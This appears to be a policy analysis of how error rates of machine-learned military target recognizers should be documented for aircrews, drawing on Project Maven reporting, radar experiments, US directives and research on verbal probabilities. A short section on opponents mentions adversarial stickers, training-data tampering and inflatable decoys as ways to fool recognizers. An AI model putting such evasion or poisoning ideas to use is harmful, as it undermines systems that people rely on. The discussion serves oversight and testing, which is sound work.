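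One likely reason is that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists other factors that change a radar image, including the position of a vehicle's moving parts, its materials, camouflage and the sensor's resolution.

The size of the drops is more useful evidence than the percentages themselves. Naming one of 40 cars, buses and lorries is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, so these percentages don't predict the performance of a launcher recognizer.

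### How common targets are

The example table does not tell a crew how far to trust a label, because that also depends on how many lorries there are for each launcher. Call that number *r*, the detection rate *d* and the false-call rate *f*. For each launcher on the road, the recognizer makes *d* correct calls and *f* × *r* false ones on average, so the share of calls that are correct is

*d* ÷ (*d* + *f* × *r*).

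On clear ground with an oblique view and five lorries per launcher, this is

0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.02 × 5) ≈ 90%.

With 50 lorries per launcher it is

0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.02 × 50) ≈ 48%.

The same calculation for all four rows gives:

| Conditions | Calls correct, 1 launcher per 5 lorries | Calls correct, 1 launcher per 50 lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, oblique view | 90% | 48% |
| Clear ground, steep view | 81% | 30% |
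| Snow, oblique view | 58% | 12% |
| Snow, steep view | 22% | 3% |

The software is identical in both columns. A crew might learn to trust it near a missile base, where most of its calls were correct, then find that more than half of its calls were wrong on a busy highway, in the same weather and from the same angle. Testers can't know in advance which column to print, because they don't know which road the crew will search. The crew may not know how many lorries there are per launcher, and intelligence officers may only be able to guess.

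A single "accuracy" figure hides a recognizer's limits. In snow with a steep view and five lorries per launcher, the recognizer finds 35% of launchers, and only 22% of the vehicles it labels as launchers are launchers. Yet it classifies 68% of all vehicles correctly, because most are lorries and it seldom mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Someone could honestly report any of the three figures as its accuracy. A recognizer that never labelled anything a launcher would be useless, but it would be right about 83% of the vehicles.

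Some US officials do take the mix of objects into account. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an argument that errors matter less at sea, because in wartime a larger share of the objects in a given area would be hostile. The formula supports this if civilian ships have had time to leave. Friendly ships in the same area would still be at risk, because the recognizer could mislabel them too.

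### Conditions nobody tested

The example table has no row for sleet, so a crew might reasonably use the row for snow. With a learned recognizer, neither the crew nor the developers can be sure that this is safe.

In December 2021, US Air Force general Daniel Simpson gave the example of an experimental target recognizer. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recognizer first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor with an oblique view. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence estimate was 90%. An operator who trusted that estimate would have expected 10 wrong answers in 100 and received about 75. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the public account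 does not show which of them caused the errors.

The longest public record of such surprises comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. A week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. By 2024 its reported accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the training data emphasized deserts and that the software performed worse elsewhere. The 80% and 60% figures probably come from different tasks, so they do not show a decline.

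Manson told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that accuracy dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green, and that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% early in the war in Ukraine. The software struggled with objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. The scores began to recover after the developers collected new satellite images and retrained it. Manson also told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

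Some of these conditions look obvious in hindsight, but others would be hard to think of even with the software in front of you, because a network can learn patterns that nobody intended. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. It still named the right vehicle type 63.3% of the time, using only the ground around the vehicle. A network trained on complete images from two simple settings then scored 96.8% on new images from those settings and 22.8% in unfamiliar ones. When Shaya trained and tested it with the background blanked out instead, the score in unfamiliar settings rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore improved accuracy in familiar settings but reduced it in new ones, and a developer who looked only at the 96.8% would have seen no sign of the problem.

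Newer software has not clearly solved this. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8% in unfamiliar settings. With the vehicles blanked out, it did better than the ordinary network, which suggests it had learned even more from the background.

Public sources give much better information about how widely forces use recognizers now in military service than about how accurate they are. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]*, reports that every branch of the US military has Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of the project. An official said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. Manson still calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool". By contrast, *Sensing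 the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, argues that image-analysis technology is mature and that the institutions have fallen behind.

These views conflict less than they seem to. SCSP bases its case on detecting changes across wide areas and monitoring objects over time, where an analyst can often check the result. Manson reports that automatic target recognition aboard drones has not been successful. Maven's software can sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but its accuracy on Chinese vessels is still unsatisfactory despite an enormous collection of images. No current public figures break down its accuracy by weather, angle and background, so outsiders can't tell how it varies with those conditions.

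### Retraining that helps and harms

Shaya's experiments show how an update can improve one error rate and worsen another, as assumed in the earlier example of three retrainings in one edition of a manual.

In one experiment, a network was trained on images of 40 vehicles taken at 15° and tested on images taken at 60°. It scored 22.4%. Shaya then replaced half the training images of 30 vehicles with images taken at 60° and left those of the other ten unchanged. At 60°, the network now scored 68.6% on the 30 vehicles but only 9.0% on the ten, and it classified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30. Apparently it had learned to classify any vehicle imaged at 60° as one of those it had been trained on at that angle.

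Averaged over all 40 vehicles, accuracy rose from 22% to about 54%. A crew that saw only that average in a release note would read of a large improvement, but if their target was among the ten, they would be worse off than before. The training images of their target had not changed, so a list of the developers' changes would not have warned them either. When the angles were only 15° apart, the loss was small, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

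Shaya describes the result as a confident misidentification. The test is better evidence of misidentification than of confidence, because the network had to choose one of 40 names and could not answer "unknown". A recognizer with that option might have used it for some of the ten.

More varied training images can also lower accuracy if they replace useful ones. With the total number of images held fixed, a network trained only on images at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained half at 15° and half at 30° scored 63.9%. Adding images without removing any might avoid this, but Shaya did not test it. The accounts of Maven's retraining for Ukraine do not give its accuracy in the desert afterwards.

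After each retraining, testers therefore have to repeat even the rows for conditions that the update was not meant to affect.

### Opponents who change appearances

Armies have long used nets, paint and dummy vehicles to deceive their enemies, and opponents tried to fool older sensors too. A learned recognizer adds weaknesses that may make no sense to a human observer. ARI, an American policy group, cites a demonstration in which researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and image-recognition software labelled it a speed limit sign, though a driver would still have seen a stop sign. An enemy who captured a recognizer, or built a similar one, could test patterns in private until one worked.

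ARI also warns that an opponent could tamper with the training images, so that the software already contains the error when it is delivered. ARI gives no measured results for either method against a military recognizer. The public evidence therefore shows that such attacks are possible, but not how well they would work on a launcher at 5 kilometres.

A cheap imitation may be enough to fool a learned recognizer. In late 2020, soldiers and Marines at Fort Liberty in North Carolina used satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This was a success because the inflatable was the exercise target, but in a war, identifying a decoy as a tank would be an error.

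Suppose an enemy puts four inflatable launchers beside each real one, on clear ground with five lorries, and the recognizer labels 92% of the inflatables as launchers. The share of calls that are correct falls from 90% to

0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.10 + 3.68) ≈ 20%.

The recognizer still detects 92% of the real launchers and labels 2% of the lorries as launchers, so both figures in the manual are correct. But four in five of the objects it identifies as launchers are not launchers, because the testers never showed it an inflatable decoy.

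### Small samples

The worst row of the example table would also be the hardest to measure, because testers would need snow, launchers, lorries and an aircraft overhead on the same day. Suppose they show the recognizer 20 lorries and it labels 5 as launchers. They would print 25%, but other true rates could easily have produced the same result.

If the true false-call rate is *p*, and each lorry is a separate trial, the chance of exactly *k* false calls in 20 is

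C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* lorries out of 20. Adding up the chances for 5 or more false calls gives 2.5% when *p* is about 9%. Any lower rate would make the result a greater fluke than that. Adding up the chances for 5 or fewer gives 2.5% when *p* is about 49%. By this standard method, the test is compatible with any true rate from roughly 9% to 49%.

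On a road with five lorries per launcher, if the detection rate really is 35%, anywhere from about 13% to 44% of calls could be correct. The test also can't show that a steep view is worse than an oblique one in snow. If testers saw 2 false calls in 20 from the oblique angle, the true false-call rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, which overlaps most of the range for the steep view. Even no false calls in 20 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. To estimate a rate of about 25% to within 5 points either way, testers would need around 290 lorries for that row alone.

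The test pictures would also have to show different lorries. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly duplicates, as Shaya points out, so 20 pictures of a single lorry count as far fewer than 20 trials. The choice of vehicles also affects the score. When Shaya repeated the experiment on ten neglected vehicles with different groups of ten, the scores ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%.

Even the largest public collection of radar images of vehicles has gaps. Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years on it, with eight people gathering images and 14 labelling them. The woodland images cover only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, and the radar took most of the images at night, in light wind, with no rain or snow. The collection would leave two of the example table's four rows mostly empty.

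Small samples are a problem for any weapon that is expensive to test, but navies could add this year's sonar trials to last year's because the sonar had stayed the same. Testers who saw 5 false calls in 20 trials of one version of a recognizer can't simply add those results to 20 trials of the next version, because the new software may behave differently in snow. After each retraining, they may have only the 20 trials of the new version to rely on, or none if it hasn't been tested yet.

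### How much of this is new?

These problems arguably predate machine learning. The performance of older sonar depended on the combination of seabed and water, minelayers chose conditions that suited them, and clutter made most sonar contacts false. Recognizers that learned the background are not new either. Shaya cites Schumacher and colleagues, who warned in 2004 and 2005 that several methods of the time scored well partly because the training and test images shared the same ground.

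Older equipment also had limits that its users discovered by accident. Manson told Hendrix about a targeting device that US forces used in Afghanistan in 2001. Its battery ran out, and when it restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The strike hit the Americans who had called it in. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot surprised the officer in charge of it, even though it followed rules that programmers had written. After a Patriot battery had shot down a friendly aircraft, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. The officer later ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. According to ARI, the officer either did not know or did not remember that it would do this.

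Crews could look up some of a recognizer's limits in a table, as they do with older equipment. One such limit depends on the angle between sensor and target, which the crew usually know, just as a gunner knows the range. Shaya proposes comparing this angle with the angles in the training images for each type of vehicle, and passing the image to a human analyst when the difference is large.

The limits of a learned recognizer differ from those of older equipment partly in degree, but the remedies differ more. After the strike in Afghanistan, a one-sentence warning to re-enter the target's coordinates after changing the battery could have protected every later user of the device. The warning would have stayed true until someone redesigned it. No such warning exists for a network that scores 97% on sand and 23% among buildings, because no one wrote or can identify the rule that failed.

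A learned recognizer's error rates are also harder to predict for conditions in which it hasn't been tested. A gunner firing at 12 kilometres can estimate the probable error from the firing table's rows for 10 and 15. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, concludes that the US Department of Defense does not appear to be developing the tools it would need to predict how accurate its algorithms will be in the field. Until it has them, a crew setting out in sleet can't work out the recognizer's error rates from the row for snow, so someone has to flight-test it in sleet.

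## What must crews be told about a learned recognizer, and who must write it down?

Suppose testers fly the recognizer in sleet and find that it misses half the launchers. US rules make the armed services responsible for ensuring that crews understand this weakness, but they don't require anyone to print the miss rate in a manual. The miss rate has to appear in a model card, a document that is part of a test strategy, but nobody has to give the card to the crew.

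### The duty to make crews understand

The main text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems. It covers weapons that fire by themselves and also semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those whose software identifies possible targets and points them out to the operator. A launcher recognizer built into an armed aircraft would therefore normally come under the directive, even though the pilot decides whether to fire.

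The heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also establish training, tactics and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy. This understanding has to extend to realistic conditions and to what an enemy might do, so it must cover netting and inflatable decoys as well as snow.

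The directive does not specify a type of document, require error rates or set an interval between reviews. A service could comply by publishing a table in a tactics manual, or by giving general advice in the manual and an hour of classroom instruction. "Periodically" could mean every two years, which in the earlier example was long enough for the recognizer to be retrained three times.

Once a limit is in the tactics, however, it binds commanders to some degree. Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region or for a particular mission, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing, training, doctrine and tactics. Tactics manuals usually leave room for judgment, but a commander who sent aircraft to hunt launchers in snow when the manual ruled it out would probably breach the directive.

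For some weapons, the directive relies on tactics to keep the wrong objects out of the sensor's view. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics to maximize the probability that the only targets in its search area are the ones they selected. With a learned recognizer, a lorry that the software labels a launcher is in effect another target. Suppose the search area contains one launcher and five lorries, and the errors on the lorries are independent. With the false-call rates in the example table, the chance of at least one false call on clear ground from an oblique angle is

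1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

In snow from a steep angle it is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

A sensible tactic might allow a shot near a few lorries in the first case and forbid it near any lorry in the second. The tactics writer needs the false-call rates to draw that distinction, but the directive does not require anyone to supply them.

### Who checks the guidance

Some weapons cannot enter service until senior officials have checked the guidance for crews. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Before fielding one, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that adequate training, tactics and doctrine are available, and that operators and commanders use them to understand the system's limitations. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

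| Where the recognizer is used | Must the service ensure that crews understand its limits? | Do senior officials check the guidance before fielding? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed aircraft whose pilot selects each target | Yes | No |
| Missile that selects its own launchers to attack | Yes | Yes |
| Crewed ship's defence against sudden missile attack, with an operator able to intervene | Yes | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Not under this directive | No |

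The second row may contain few weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, there are no reports of the US military deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons. The article also describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole attack by itself, but whose design and standard operating procedure reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. For a weapon like this, an instruction such as "the operator shall confirm each target" can help keep the weapon out of the review that would have examined that instruction.

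The last row shows a larger gap, because a crew may fire at a vehicle that an unarmed drone's software has labelled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House draft of the defence bill that would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, including software for developing targets. That wording seems to cover the drone's software.

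The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver removes the outside check on whether the service has met its duty to its crews, but the duty remains.

Retraining a recognizer may not prompt another review by the officials either. A new version of an approved weapon needs one only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Version 2 in the earlier example mislabelled more lorries, but it had the same mission and targets, so a program office could reasonably conclude that the old approval still applied. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing after changes to ensure that they have not degraded "critical safety features", but it doesn't link those tests to a new page or notice for crews.

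### The revision ordered in June 2026

The 2023 wording may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The memorandum also ordered an annual review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Agency heads must review their related policies and guidance every year too, but the memorandum does not mention tactics manuals.

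Other parts of NSPM-11 affect crews less directly. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to create a curriculum to keep relevant personnel informed about the capabilities and limitations of current AI. A general course could teach a pilot that recognizers often do badly in unfamiliar conditions, but not that version 2 has trouble with lorries under tarpaulins. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone in the government should therefore know about each retraining, but the squadron that flies with the retrained system may not.

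The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and some in Congress worry about the effect on testing. A week after its release, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revised directive shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Less testing would also give manual writers fewer results to print. If testers had time for only the two clear-ground rows of the example table, the manual could not include figures for snow, even if a rule on crew guidance required them.

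### Model cards

The Department of Defense's test rules are much more specific about numbers. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing (testing under realistic conditions) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on software trained on labelled examples, which includes most target recognizers. Unlike the directive, it isn't limited to weapons, so it would normally also cover a recognizer on an unarmed drone.

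Under this manual, the test strategy for each system must include model cards. A model card is a short document that describes the software's capabilities and limitations and gives test results "in a variety of conditions" relevant to the software's intended use. This is very close to what a crew would need, and the example table could be the main part of a model card.

The strategy must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy alone can hide a recognizer's weaknesses. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of calls that are correct. The false-call rate isn't among the three, though a reader can work it out from precision and recall if the card also gives the mix of vehicles in the test. Suppose the card gives a recall of 92% and a precision of 90%, from a test with five lorries per launcher. The false-call rate is then

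0.92 × (1 − 0.90) ÷ (0.90 × 5) ≈ 2%.

A staff officer could use this rate to calculate the lower precision to expect on a busier road. An officer who doesn't know the mix of vehicles might expect 90% there too.

The manual also requires test plans to state how often developers train the software, to track its versions, and to relate changes in performance to earlier tests. The strategy must identify which measures testers will need to repeat after the system enters service. Together, these requirements could supply nearly all the information in a notice such as "Netted launchers detected: 85%, was 70%".

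DoD Manual 5000.101 requires a model card so that "stakeholders" know what the software can do, but it doesn't require the program manager, who runs the system's development and purchase, to send the card to the officer who writes the tactics manual. Crews are arguably stakeholders, but a squadron wouldn't normally consult a test strategy, and the DoD manual doesn't name any crew publication that should repeat the card's contents.

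Testers must evaluate the instructions given to users, and how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to work. They must also evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behaviour and react to it. So a tester could find that the instructions never mention snow, or that pilots who have read them still trust the labels in snow. The manual doesn't specify who must then correct the instructions, or by when. The Navy's 2008 aviation rules linked testing to tactics more directly, because the Navy's operational test force wrote a tactics guide itself.

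The department has also published guidebooks on developmental testing, which is done while engineers are still working on the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and a companion for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. Tactics writers could use results from this testing to write a first draft of the limits before the first crews receive the equipment.

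### Britain and NATO

British and NATO principles also call for AI to be understood. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways to achieve it. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Neither principle, as worded, specifies a crew document or an error rate. The British one does at least make understanding a matter for the system's designers as well as for those who write manuals and train crews.

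### Should the rules fix the written form?

The US rules, then, do demand understanding and leave its written form open for crews, while giving testers a fairly definite form:

| | Directive 3000.09 | DoD Manual 5000.101 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be informed | Operators and commanders | "Stakeholders" | Relevant personnel |
| About what | Limits of a particular system | Limits and test results of a particular model | Limits of current AI in general |
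| Where | Training, tactics and doctrine | Model card in the test strategy | Curriculum |
| Who is responsible | Heads of services and agencies | Mainly the program manager | Pentagon and director of national intelligence |
| Are error rates required? | No | Yes, though not necessarily the false-call rate | No |

There are good reasons to leave the form open. A soldier with a small attack drone may have only a screen and a pocket card, while a cruiser has a library and a training team. Some limits may be better shown on a display than on a page. Directive 3000.09 requires displays that give operators "transparent feedback on system status", and a display could show the software version and alert the crew when the viewing angle is outside the tested range. A prescribed form can also go out of date, or fail to ensure that manuals include the important facts. The Navy's detailed 2002 specification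 for combat system manuals did not ensure that they included error rates for automatic identification, and the Navy replaced it after five years.

Testing users also checks more directly than inspecting their manuals whether pilots can predict when the recognizer will fail, which is the real aim. It hardly matters whether they learned this from a table or an instructor, and a manual has failed if they can't do it, even if every figure is in the right place.

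But such a trial covers one group of pilots with one version of the software. Pilots who join the squadron two years later may be using version 4, and what they know about it depends on what someone wrote down or remembered to tell them. A headquarters can also check in a minute whether a page gives the software version and the false-call rate in snow, but it would have to test 40 crews to find out whether they understand the recognizer.

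The more serious problem is that everyone can comply without the crew learning the false-call rate. The program manager completes the model card, the testers report their results, and the tactics officer writes that the recognizer is "less reliable in snow". The service then trains its pilots on that sentence and certifies them. Each has arguably met the rules, but a pilot over a snowy road still doesn't know that the false-call rate from a steep angle is 25%.

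The arguments for freedom apply mainly to the format, and a rule could fix only the contents. It could require the program manager to give crews the measured error rates for each version, with the test conditions, the number of trials and a list of conditions not yet tested. The service could choose whether to put these in a manual, on a card or on the display. This would delay an urgent update only slightly, because the figures already have to be in the test documents. If nobody has had time to test the new version in snow, the program manager can write "not tested in snow" and release the update the same day.

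## Can a recognizer's error rates be written as a warning, a caution or a limitation?

Even if a rule required the program manager to supply error rates for crews, a tactics officer would still have to decide how to word them. From the example table, the officer could write any of four entries. Three are short:

1. A warning in words: "The recognizer may misidentify civilian vehicles in snow. Firing on its label alone may kill civilians."
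2. A warning with a number: "In snow, the recognizer labels 10 to 25 of every 100 lorries as launchers. Firing on its label alone may kill civilians."
3. A flat limitation: "Do not rely on the recognizer in snow."

The fourth is a table in the ordinary text:

| Conditions | Launchers labelled launcher, of 100 | Lorries labelled launcher, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, oblique view | 92 | 2 |
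| Clear ground, steep view | 85 | 4 |
| Snow, oblique view | 70 | 10 |
| Snow, steep view | 35 | 25 |

It has a note underneath: "Software version 1, tested February 2025. Not tested in sleet, rain or darkness, or against inflatable decoys. Do not use these figures for any other version."

### Scoring the four entries

Suppose relying on a label means sending an aircraft to the vehicle, where the crew still check it by eye before firing. Suppose also that the trip is worthwhile only if at least 80% of the recognizer's labels are correct. The 80% is illustrative and doesn't come from any law or official standard. It would be far too low if the crew fired without checking, because one attack in five would hit a lorry.

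Four sets of conditions and two traffic mixes make eight cases:

| Conditions | Lorries per launcher | Calls correct | At least 80%? | Does the snow limitation permit reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, oblique view | 5 | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Clear ground, steep view | 5 | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| Clear ground, oblique view | 50 | 48% | No | Yes |
| Clear ground, steep view | 50 | 30% | No | Yes |
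| Snow, oblique view | 5 | 58% | No | No |
| Snow, steep view | 5 | 22% | No | No |
| Snow, oblique view | 50 | 12% | No | No |
| Snow, steep view | 50 | 3% | No | No |

Only two of the eight cases pass. The flat limitation sorts six correctly, but both of its errors permit reliance where most of the recognizer's calls are wrong. These errors occur on the busy road in good weather, because the limitation ignores how common targets are. The order "never rely on the recognizer" would also sort six correctly, and its two errors would only forbid reliance where the recognizer is useful.

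The warning in words is harder to score because it gives no instruction for using a label for anything short of firing. A crew who stop relying on the recognizer in snow get the same six cases right as with the flat limitation, while those who treat the warning as a formality and rely on every label get only two right.

The warning with a number gives a careful reader firmer grounds for distrusting the recognizer in snow. Even if it detected every launcher, a false-call rate of 10% with five lorries per launcher would make at most

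1 ÷ (1 + 0.10 × 5) ≈ 67%

of its calls correct. The reader still has no figure for clear ground, so the score is six again. A hurried reader could do worse, by taking "10 of every 100 lorries" to mean that 10 of every 100 labels are wrong. That reader would think 90% of calls were correct in snow from an oblique angle, rely on them in both traffic mixes, and get only four cases right.

The table is the only entry from which a crew can sort all eight cases, but as drafted it is easy to misuse. The crew has to estimate the traffic and do the calculation, and a crew who made the hurried reader's mistake would again get four right.

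The writer could fix this by doing the calculation in advance. With detection rate *d* and false-call rate *f*, at least 80% of calls are correct if there are no more than *d*/(4*f*) lorries per launcher. On clear ground, this limit is 11 from an oblique angle and 5 from a steep one. In snow, it is 1 from an oblique angle and about a third from a steep one, which means the recognizer reaches 80% only if there are at least about three launchers per lorry. With these limits in an extra column, the crew would only have to compare one number with their estimate of lorries per launcher.

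A flat limitation could also include traffic: "Rely on the recognizer only on clear ground with no more than five lorries per launcher." This sorts all eight cases correctly, so the original limitation failed mainly because it left out traffic, and only partly because it was flat. But the new limitation also forbids reliance with eight lorries per launcher from an oblique angle, where 85% of calls would be correct. It also sets the same 80% threshold for everyone. If a commander needed 90%, only the first case in the table would pass, while at 50% the fifth would pass as well. The original snow limitation would get five of the eight right at either level. A crew with the error rates can apply whatever threshold their mission requires.

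This scoring leaves out launchers that the recognizer misses. With five lorries per launcher, about 1 in 60 unlabelled vehicles is a launcher on clear ground seen from an oblique angle, compared with about 1 in 7 in snow seen from a steep angle. A crew who treated an unlabelled vehicle as harmless would be taking a much bigger risk in the snow, and neither warning covers that risk. A caution is the natural place for it, at least in manuals that define cautions to include mission failure. The caution could read, "In snow, the recognizer misses 30 to 65 of every 100 launchers."

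### How people read "may", "likely" and "unlikely"

The warning in words depends heavily on "may", and researchers have little data on how readers interpret it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies in which people translated such expressions into probabilities. "May" averaged about 50%, but from only 27 responses, compared with 1,752 for "unlikely", which averaged about 20%. If pilots read the warning the same way, they would expect the recognizer to mislabel about half the lorries in snow, when it mislabels 10% or 25%.

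Readers also disagree about related words. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports on an online quiz whose more than 5,000 participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" meant the higher probability. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance. Participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical, but an interest in probability is unlikely to have made them disagree more.

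Writers also use "may" for things that are not in doubt. *Examining the language demands of informed consent documents* analysed leaflets for patients considering a cancer trial. In these leaflets, "may" usually marked something uncertain, such as a side effect, but it also described settled procedures, such as collecting information from hospital notes. In a military manual, "may" formally means that something is permitted.

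Food labels show how people treat a familiar "may" warning. Makers print "may contain nuts" on products that could be contaminated, usually without indicating how likely this is. In a 2006 American survey described in *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content*, over 40% of young adults with food allergies ignored such labels. Small changes in wording also affected people's choices, although they gave no definite information about the risk. *Characteristics and purchasing behaviours of food-allergic consumers* cites a British survey of parents of children with nut allergies, in which more than 80% would avoid a product labelled "may contain nuts", but only about 60% would refuse to buy one labelled "may contain traces of nuts". Both groups had a strong reason to take the warnings seriously, and pilots could grow just as used to reading that a recognizer "may misidentify civilian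 vehicles".

"Likely" and "unlikely" are better studied, and readers disagree about them as well. Mauboussin and Mauboussin's *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* describes a well-known test in which about two dozen NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, agreed on what some expressions meant and differed widely on others. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that had asked people to put numbers on such words. The average estimate for "rare" was 10%, which is high for a side effect, and answers varied widely within and between studies.

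Training in statistics doesn't seem to help much. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), statisticians and other people interpreted the phrases very similarly, although the statisticians perhaps gave slightly more extreme answers for the strongest phrases.

Official scales are supposed to solve this by giving each word a range, but the ranges differ. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55–80%. On NATO's 2016 scale, reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60–90%. In snow, from an oblique angle and with five lorries per launcher, 58% of the recognizer's calls are correct. A writer could describe such a call as "likely" to be correct under the American scale but not under NATO's.

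A word can also be correct on the official scale and still mislead. On the American scale, "unlikely" starts at 20%, so a careful writer could describe a false-call rate of 25% by printing "In snow from a steep angle, the recognizer is unlikely to label a lorry as a launcher." With five lorries per launcher, 78% of its launcher labels would be wrong. The sentence gives the chance of error for a single lorry, but the crew meet many, and hardly any reader would work out the share of wrong labels from the word "unlikely" alone.

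*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people translate negatively worded expressions, such as "unlikely", into numbers less precisely than positive ones. Readers might therefore agree more closely on the meaning of "will usually label a lorry correctly" than on that of "is unlikely to mislabel a lorry", but the first wording also sounds more reassuring, which is the wrong effect for a warning.

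### Numbers beside words

The obvious remedy is to print the number next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities* on 924 members of the public. Each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers then measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader answered 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges together covered 19 percentage points and shared 10 of them, an overlap of 53%.

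Readers who saw only the words averaged 32%, while those who also saw the official range in brackets after the word averaged 66%. Two other groups could look up the range, through a link to a table or by moving the mouse over the word, and averaged 39% and 40%. Only 47% of the people with the link opened the table, and those who did typically looked at it for two of the eight sentences.

Pilots may well skip a table of error rates in the same way if it is in an annex or behind a link in an electronic manual. They have more reason to look at it than volunteers in an online survey, but less time. The fourth entry should therefore be on the page where the crew read about searching a road.

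The order of word and number also affects how people interpret a probability. The European food safety agency's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came alone or first, more people chose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the event would hardly ever happen. When the number came first, the answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one. For a recognizer, it is probably safest to give only the number, since "25 of 100 lorries" is already short.

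Counts such as "25 of 100 lorries" are often easier to reason with than percentages, but only if they reflect how common each kind of object is. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. In a 1995 experiment, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems similar to working out what share of a recognizer's calls are correct. The students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with percentages and about 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a similar gain, from about 4% to 24%, though in both studies most answers were still wrong with natural frequencies.

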